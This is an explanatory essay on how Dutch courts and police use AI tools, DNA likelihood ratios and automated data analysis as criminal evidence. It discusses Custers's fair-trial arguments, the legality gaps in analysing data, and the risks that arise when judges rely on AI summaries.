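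The judgment in Marengo, a large trial about gangland killings, shows how far this right extends. The defence complained that it had no access to Hansken's source data or software and could not get a second expert opinion. According to Robroek, the court accepted that letting the results of complex algorithms lead a case is a danger when nobody can check them, and said that the defence must be able to test whether Hansken's results are reliable. But it held that a general complaint about insufficient checks was not enough, since the defence had always been able to ask the examining magistrate for a search of the source data, for instance with specific search terms, and had not done so.

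In cases that reached the Supreme Court in 2022 and 2023, the judges saw no reason to doubt Hansken's reliability or the authenticity of the messages. Advocate General Harteveld, an adviser to the Supreme Court, separated these two questions and thought that the search engine did not affect the reliability of the underlying data. That addresses a defendant's claim that the software garbled or invented a message, but not a claim that the police missed one, because a selection of authentic messages can still be misleading. *AI systems and evidence law in the Netherlands* (2023) proposes rights that address this problem more directly, including a say for the defence in what counts as relevant and a part in the search for exonerating evidence.

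### Newer tools and the limits of human review

Other Dutch police tools automate more of the selection. The Blavatnik School of Government describes the Threat to Life model, which was trained on messages that police experts had labelled as serious threats. It gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, and officers read the highest-scoring ones first to try to prevent murders and kidnappings. BriefCam uses neural networks to make video searchable, so an investigator can search for, for example, a person in a yellow jacket cycling from left to right.

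CATCH compares the face of an unknown person with photos in a police database and proposes candidates for experts to assess. In 2024, investigators submitted 884 usable images, and 499 of them (56%) produced a match, up from 20% two years earlier. The figures do not show how many matches were correct, and Dutch courts do not accept a facial recognition hit as sufficient evidence on its own.

The police have also tried a prototype named Al Capone, which reads an anonymised case file on environmental crime and suggests laws and court rulings that might apply. Nieuws.nl's *Politie zet AI ‘Al Capone’ in en vindt plots nieuwe sporen* (2026) reports that detectives found two to nine new lines of inquiry per case, some in investigations more than a year old, and judged almost two thirds of the suggestions relevant. These results come from the police and the developer after a small pilot, and new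 lines of inquiry may not lead to convictions.

Custers welcomed such uses in February 2026, when he discussed extra police funding on the current affairs programme EenVandaag. According to Leiden University's *AI can improve police work*, he thought AI could help officers draft statements, find patterns in case files and search camera footage and intercepted calls. He also warned that AI can point to the wrong suspect or reinforce ethnic profiling, and argued that a human should always review its use in police work.

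Human review is better at catching false positives than false negatives. An expert can reject a face that the software proposes, and an officer who reads a flagged message can see that it was a joke. But nobody reviews a threatening message that the model scored at 0.1, because the score is meant to save people from reading low-scoring messages. To catch those errors, the police would have to read a random sample of the messages that the software ranked lowest.

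Citizens now also use AI in investigations. In 2026 a citizens' group called Bureau Dupin used it to help identify a new suspect in the murder of Marja Nijholt in Oss, a case that was 13 years old. In Leiden University's *Citizens and AI could revolutionise policing*, Custers said that AI makes such work far more effective and can find facts that people overlooked. He worried about how courts would treat the evidence and about the presumption of innocence. He also pointed out that the group's sensitive information ends up with American technology companies, which might legally count as a data leak.

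### DNA mixtures and likelihood ratios

After discussing how evidence is found, Custers discusses how it is weighed, using DNA as his main example. A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. At each place on the DNA that a laboratory tests, a person has at most two variants, so a mixture from two people can show up to four. The laboratory can see the variants but not which ones came from the same person. If there is little DNA, some variants may not show up.

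Probabilistic genotyping software goes through the combinations of people's DNA that could have produced the mixture and calculates how well each one explains the measurements, including the signal strength of each variant. It can then assess whether a particular suspect's DNA is likely to be in the mixture.

Custers distinguishes the probability of a match from the reliability of that probability. If the probability is 95% with an error margin of 3%, the true figure lies between 92% and 98%. With a margin of 12%, the same 95% would be much less informative to a court. He expects self-learning systems and very large datasets to reduce these margins.

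The distinction is sound, but forensic laboratories do not normally report a 95% probability that the DNA is the suspect's. DNAxs, the Forensic Institute's software, calculates a likelihood ratio, and it does so with statistics that are not self-learning. The likelihood ratio compares two explanations:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unknown person contributed instead*

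A ratio of 100,000 means that the results are 100,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. How probable it is that he did contribute also depends on the other evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two:

*odds after the DNA evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

Suppose that before the DNA test, the odds that the suspect left the trace are 1 to 10,000, perhaps because about 10,000 other people in the area could equally well have left it. A likelihood ratio of 100,000 turns these into odds of 10 to 1. That is a probability of 10 in 11, or about 91%. The same DNA result leads to very different conclusions in other cases:

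| Odds before the DNA evidence | Odds after it | Probability that the suspect left the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |

The prosecutor's fallacy is to ignore the first column. A prosecutor hears that the results are 100,000 times less probable if someone else left the trace, and tells the court that there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone else did. In the example, that chance is about 1 in 11, so the probability that the suspect left the trace is 91%, not 99.999%.

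Custers and Stevens mention this fallacy together with its opposite, the defence attorney's fallacy. A defence lawyer might argue that in a city of a million people, about ten others would match just as well, so the DNA proves almost nothing. But the test has cut the number of possible sources from a million to about eleven, and an alibi or a phone record may rule out the other ten.

Custers's error margin still matters here because the likelihood ratio is itself an estimate. If the ratio could be anywhere from 50,000 to 200,000, the 91% in the example becomes a range from 83% to 95%. Better data can narrow that range, but the odds before the test depend on the rest of the case and are for the court to judge. Even a firm conclusion about whose DNA it is doesn't establish how it got there, since the suspect may have visited the place innocently.

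Custers also worries about who can challenge such evidence. Defendants may find it harder to dispute a number than a narrative account. In a highly specialised field, the few experts often know each other, which increases the risk of tunnel vision. When a case combines several techniques, there may be no expert who understands all of them, and the judges who have to oversee the whole case are lawyers rather than technical experts.

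### Comparing stories about a crime

Attaching numbers to stories can make them easier to judge. Custers, who cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, argues that evolution has made people quick to spot causes, so a narrative often convinces them more than a statistic does. He thinks people assess probabilities much better when they can compare different scenarios.

Software can help by setting out rival accounts of a crime and showing how strongly each piece of evidence supports each account. In an invented burglary case, the suspect says he was visiting a friend next door. His phone was in the street at the time, which is equally likely on both accounts, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Glass from the broken window was on his jacket, which might be 30 times more likely if he is the burglar. The friend confirms the visit, which might be four times more likely if the suspect is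 innocent. If these pieces of evidence are independent, the software multiplies 1 by 30 and divides by 4, which gives a combined likelihood ratio of 7.5 in favour of the burglary account.

Comparing the accounts helps to avoid the mistake of giving evidence too much weight because it fits one of them. The phone fits the burglary perfectly and would sound damning in a prosecutor's speech, but it does not help to choose between the accounts. The display also shows which part of an account needs more evidence, in this case the friend's statement. Custers adds that software could calculate many combinations and suggest scenarios nobody had thought of.

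Laboratories can measure how easily glass sticks to clothing, but someone has to estimate how often friends lie about a visit, because nobody has measured it. Assuming the friend's statement is only twice as likely if the suspect is innocent, the result doubles to 15 to 1. The software can make such an estimate look as reliable as the laboratory's measurements. The software is most useful when the court can change the estimates and see whether the conclusion still holds.

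Custers and Stevens think that data can be more objective than witnesses, but they do not expect it to replace them. Memories fade, and victims under great stress may block out details or misjudge how long something took. A phone record can fill such gaps or show that a statement is wrong. But the people involved in a trial need to be heard to experience it as fair, and judges still have to fit the data into an account of what happened. For example, a location record can show that a phone was in a street at nine o'clock, but the court may need a witness to learn who was carrying it and why.

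## Fair trial and legality in Custers's work, and the safeguards he proposes

Police collect location records and often analyse them together with a great deal of other data before the records reach a court. In *The Use of Data as Evidence in Dutch Criminal Courts*, Custers and Stevens (2021) found that Dutch law has many rules on collecting data but almost none on automated analysis. They kept this conclusion when they expanded the article in 2024.

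### Many rules for collecting data, few for analysing it

The gap matters because of the legality principle in the Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure. The police may use a method that infringes fundamental rights only if an act of parliament authorizes it in enough detail. Courts make an exception for minor infringements, for which the general description of the police's task in the Police Act is enough. For example, the police may send a suspect's phone a hidden text message that generates location data. But they need a specific power if they do this so often or for so long that they get a complete picture of part of the suspect's private life.

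Police can get such a picture just by analysing data they already hold. A year of number-plate photos, for example, may reveal where a car's owner prays and whom she visits at night, though a single photo reveals little.

Custers and Stevens make four observations about Dutch law:

- It hardly stops the authorities from collecting data as evidence, partly because courts rarely attach serious consequences to unlawful collection.
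- The Code of Criminal Procedure covers collection, while separate acts on police and judicial data cover processing. The two sets of rules use different definitions and never refer to each other.
- Rules on automated analysis are missing at every stage, from preventing crime to carrying out sentences.
- Judges may need more expertise to assess digital evidence.

Custers and Stevens contrast this with Article 60 of the Dutch Intelligence Agencies Act, which expressly allows the intelligence services to analyse their own datasets and open sources automatically, including for profiling and finding patterns. Criminal law has no such article, so it is unclear whether the police may do the same. Custers and Stevens take no position on whether the police should, but they want the law clarified through legislation or perhaps policies. Policies would not be enough for intrusive analysis, because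 the legality principle requires an act of parliament for it.

### What the defence cannot check

As the Webcam blackmailer case showed, the defence may not know what is missing from the file. The analysis may also depend on other people's data, which a suspect may not be allowed to see. A risk score, for example, has meaning only in comparison with other people. Without their data, the defence cannot repeat the analysis to see whether other choices would have changed the result. If the software is self-learning, even the prosecutor may not know how it reached its result.

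Data protection law gives suspects rights to information, access and correction, but the authorities can block these during an investigation. Custers and Stevens call such rights "somewhat of a farce".

In the 2022 chapter, Custers compares this prospect to Kafka's novel *The Trial*. He fears that suspects will not know what they are accused of, where the accusation comes from or what information it is based on. The first fear seems exaggerated, because a defendant in a criminal court receives a written charge. The last is realistic, because a defendant can know the charge without knowing why a program picked him out of thousands of people.

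### Where the finding goes too far

Custers and Stevens write that the Law Enforcement Directive, unlike the EU's general data protection regulation (GDPR), contains no right to object to automated decisions, which leaves the police more room for profiling. The Directive does not explicitly state such a right, but its Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National law may allow exceptions only with safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity or health.

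In one respect a prohibition protects people better than a right to object, because it also covers those who never learn that the police profiled them. But it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision formally falls outside it if a probation officer reads the OxRec score and then writes the advice. The EU's Court of Justice may have narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it held in SCHUFA, a case about credit scores under the GDPR, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

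Custers and Stevens also say they have seen no provision like Article 60 in other member states. Their footnote cites a 2017 comparison of data protection law. The German state of Hesse gave its police an explicit power to analyse data automatically in 2018, and Hamburg did the same in 2019. The police in Hesse used the power for hessenDATA, a platform that links separate police databases and is built on software from the American company Palantir.

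Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled both provisions unconstitutional on 16 February 2023. It held that linking data the police already hold lawfully is a new interference with people's rights, because it can reveal things that no single file contains. The conditions for such analysis must get stricter as the police use more data and more powerful methods. For the most intrusive analyses, the police need sufficiently specific signs of a danger to a particularly important interest, such as someone's life. Lawmakers may set a lower threshold if they restrict the data and the methods.

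The German laws contradict what Custers and Stevens suggest about other countries, but the ruling supports their main point that analysis needs its own rules. It also offers a way to decide how strict those rules should be, which Custers and Stevens do not. The ruling helps the defence less, because the laws concerned preventing crimes, not proving them in court.

The new Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure should narrow the gap somewhat. It will replace a code from 1926, and as of 2026 the government was aiming for it to take effect in 2029. In the draft that Custers and Stevens describe, a computer search needs higher approval the more "systematic" it is, meaning roughly the more complete a picture it will give of someone's life. A prosecutor can order a systematic search, but a seriously systematic one also needs a warrant from the investigating judge.

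These thresholds depend on what investigators will learn from a device, so they regulate more than its seizure. They determine who must approve a search, but they don't regulate how the software may select material or what the defence may check. Custers and Stevens also worry that courts almost never treat a search as serious enough to need the judge's approval. EU law has since become stricter. In its Landeck ruling of October 2024, the Court of Justice held that if police access to a phone could seriously infringe the owner's privacy, a court or an independent authority must normally approve it in advance.

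### iTrechter and the rules the police did not follow

The Dutch police already analyse data on a large scale with iTrechter ("i-funnel"). Roadside cameras read the number plate of every passing car, and the software looks for patterns that match profiles of criminal behaviour. Officers decide which matches to follow up, and a single match is not enough for them to use police powers.

The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined how one motorway team used the system. It tested 48 risks and found most of them wholly or partly under control (*Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)*, 2026). A prosecutor must approve every profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had never done the data protection impact assessment that the law requires. They also did not track what the matches led to, so it is unknown how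 many of the cars they followed up were connected to a crime.

The Court of Audit gave parliament further details in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). For about half of the profiles it examined, the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data. They had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can occur when the behaviour in a profile is more common in one ethnic group.

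As with OxRec, missing rules are only part of the problem. Any new rules on analysis would need stronger enforcement, and Custers and Stevens note that no member state has introduced significant fines for breaching the Directive.

Parliament may soon want more of these tools. In November 2026, Mathlouti and Struijs (2026), in *Motie van de leden Mathlouti en Struijs over inzicht in de AI-toepassingen*, asked the government to list the AI applications the police use and plan how to expand the successful ones responsibly. They asked how much time and capacity the tools save and how they improve investigations, but not how often the tools are wrong.

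### Why Custers thinks judges must understand the technology

Rules on analysis protect a defendant only if a judge can tell when the police have broken them. In *A fair trial in complex technology cases*, Custers (2024) argues that judges need a basic understanding of any technology that plays a key role in a case. He bases this on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees the right to a fair trial.

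His argument begins with equality of arms. If a technology leads to a decision about someone's legal position, that person needs to know how it works in order to respond. The judge also has to examine the facts. The European Court of Human Rights requires courts to have "full jurisdiction", and it has found a violation where a court did not examine facts crucial to the dispute. Custers reasons that judges cannot critically examine what they do not understand. He adds that the mere risk of misunderstanding may make a trial unfair, whatever its outcome.

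The step from jurisdiction to understanding is Custers's own. A court without technical knowledge can still examine the facts and ask for help, which a court without jurisdiction may not do. His point about mere risk is also too broad. Judges regularly rule on medicine and psychiatry without training in either, and few of those trials would be fair if a risk of misunderstanding were enough to make a trial unfair.

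He finds more specific support in C-276/01, known as Steffensen, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2003. The case was about laboratory tests of food on which the manufacturer had not been able to get a second opinion. By Custers's own account, the duty to exclude evidence arises when three conditions are met:

1. A party had no real opportunity to comment effectively on the evidence.
2. The evidence comes from a technical field that the judges do not know.
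3. It is likely to have a preponderant influence on how they assess the facts.

Custers concludes that judges must have enough expertise or else exclude the evidence. This leaves out the first condition in Steffensen, which concerns the party's opportunity to comment on the evidence. Under that ruling, the party's comments matter so much partly because the judges lack expertise, and nobody else in the courtroom is likely to spot a laboratory's mistake. If the defence has had the data and its own expert, Steffensen gives no reason to exclude the evidence. Custers's rule could also harm defendants, since a judge who does not understand DNA analysis would have to exclude a result that clears the accused.

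The ruling therefore supports giving the defence access and counter-expertise more than it supports educating judges. But judges still need some understanding, because when two experts disagree, a judge who can follow neither must choose between them largely by their reputation and manner.

Dutch criminal courts already have a test for disputed expert evidence. They must examine whether the expert is qualified, which method the expert used, why that method is reliable and whether the expert can apply it properly. A court that rejects a complaint about unreliable evidence must also give reasons, and must explain them more fully when the defence has substantiated the complaint well. Defendants who cannot see the data can make only vague complaints, so the test helps them less when more of the analysis is hidden.

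### Three Dutch courts and their different approaches

Custers illustrates his argument with three cases, none of which is a criminal trial. In the first, former Uber drivers asked the company for their personal data and whether it profiled them. Uber denied that its system "Driver's Profiles" contained driver profiles. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this without asking what data the system processed. It also accepted that the processing did not significantly affect the drivers, although the profiles helped to determine which rides they got. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned most of the ruling. It held that Uber had to give more detailed reasons for withholding information, because Uber held most of the facts.

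Custers suspects that the first court did not understand the technology, or perhaps the GDPR. But a court needs scepticism more than technical knowledge to ask what a system called "Driver's Profiles" contains. The appeal court also put much of the burden of explanation on the company, which knew what the system held.

In the second case, the city of Eindhoven used risk profiles to find addresses where it suspected benefit or tax fraud. It called them "wonderment addresses" and carried out home visits and passport checks there. One of the people affected went to court. In 2020 the highest court for social security disputes found that it could not rule out discrimination, because the city could not sufficiently explain how its analysis selected addresses. The investigation and the evidence of fraud were therefore unlawful.

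Custers approves of the court's caution but thinks it did too little to form its own judgment. He argues that if the city's method had been lawful and the judges had simply not understood the explanation, the city would not have had a fair trial. That is a reasonable concern in general, but here the city did not explain its method adequately, and an authority that cannot explain why it searched someone's home should bear the consequences.

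The third case is about AERIUS, a computer model that calculates how much nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry ends up in nature reserves. The Council of State, the highest general administrative court, studied the model in detail, and one of its rulings refers to 1,500 pages of maps and tables. In 2017 it held that authorities using such automated systems must publish their design choices, assumptions and data fully, in time and on their own initiative. In 2019 it ruled that the government could not use its nitrogen programme as a basis for permits, which halted many building projects. Custers considers the court's detailed scrutiny the best approach for a fair trial, but warns that it is slow, creates backlogs and requires highly skilled judges, who are scarce.

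The AERIUS approach is hard to transfer to criminal law. A government can publish a nitrogen model, but if the police published exactly how iTrechter selects cars, criminals could learn to avoid it. The police could still disclose the details to the judge and the defence under restrictions. The Eindhoven approach faces the obstacle that Dutch criminal courts are reluctant to exclude unlawfully obtained evidence. Yet there is more reason to demand an explanation in a criminal trial than in a dispute about taxi data, because the prosecution has to prove its case and the defendant may go to prison.

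### What the remedies would cost

Custers does not expect every judge to become a technical expert. One remedy is to train "T-shaped lawyers", whose deep knowledge of law is the stem of the T and whose general knowledge of other fields is the bar. People disagree about which other fields to include, with proposals ranging from programming and statistics to emotional intelligence. To fit these in, students would need longer degrees or would learn less law. Custers also doubts that training is enough, since lawyers with extra training in statistics still fell for the prosecutor's fallacy.

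Courts can also consult experts, and 22 EU countries have official registers to help them find good ones. The Dutch register for forensic experts dates from 2010 and registers people for five years at a time. Such registers need steady funding, and the one for England and Wales disappeared when the government stopped paying for it. Judges also have to recognise when they need an expert, just as a family doctor, in Custers's comparison, must know when to send a patient to a specialist. Registers of experts do not assess software, so they would not have revealed the errors in OxRec.

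An expert judge would go further by joining the bench and helping to decide the case, as already happens in disciplinary tribunals. Custers would probably keep lawyers in the majority. An expert on the bench would help judges who cannot follow an expert's report, but could weaken the defence. The expert judge may explain the software to colleagues in private, where lawyers cannot ask questions as they can of an expert witness in open court. The parties would then lose the chance to comment, which was central to Steffensen.

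Specialised courts could build up knowledge and rule more consistently. Custers mentions the Technology and Construction Court in the UK and the maritime chamber in Rotterdam. Critics fear that such courts are more open to political and economic influence, and setting them up may take legal reform, money and time. They also suit shipping better than crime, because phone data can matter in almost any criminal case, from burglary to murder. A court for technologically complex crimes would therefore have no obvious limit on which cases it heard.

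Custers's last two options lie outside the courts. Centres of expertise could train judges and answer general questions, while supervisors such as data protection authorities could resolve some disputes without a lawsuit. A supervisor cannot decide whether someone is guilty, but it could find faults in a police system before its results reach a trial. For criminal cases, the most promising combination is a centre that tests widely used tools once for all courts, together with experts whom the defence can afford. These experts could check how the police used a tool in a particular case.

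### When judges use AI themselves

Judges may also come to rely on AI in their own work. The Dutch judiciary introduced the assistant RechtspraakGPT in December 2025. According to Hogeschool Leiden (2026), it summarises, structures and rewrites texts, and the judiciary intends it for tasks outside the handling of cases. Lawyers use AI too. In Universiteit Leiden's *What does the popularity of AI mean for the legal field?*, Custers warns that expensive research tools could disadvantage parties who cannot afford them. He does not expect AI to replace lawyers.

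Custers's fair-trial argument implies that a judge must check any ruling an AI proposes. He writes that if judges followed experts blindly, the experts would in effect decide the cases, and the same would be true of software. He also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated decisions too easily.

Such a check may not solve a problem raised by Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks, two researchers at the University of Amsterdam. They warn that AI can influence what judges see in a case in the first place, according to Mr. Online's *Onderzoekers waarschuwen* (2026). Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026) reports that they are concerned with judicial perception, the ability to notice the important facts of a case and give them their proper value.

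Suppose an AI summarises a long case file and proposes a conviction. The judge can check every sentence of the summary against the file and find no mistake. But if the summary leaves out that the main witness changed her story after speaking to the victim's brother, nothing in it will prompt the judge to look for that. Reading the whole file first would solve this, but would use up most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

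Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, extends the concern from single cases to the law as a whole, but acknowledges that perception-based approaches are a minority view. The argument resembles Custers's fear that automatic enforcement makes a legal system rigid. If judges stop noticing facts that don't fit the usual pattern, they also lose chances to refine the rules.

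Banks (2026) concludes in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that overseeing high-risk decision support systems is too big a task for judges alone. A centre of expertise could take over part of it. For example, the centre could run a summarising tool on hundreds of old case files and count how often the tool leaves out a fact that mattered to the verdict. No judge can do this during a trial.
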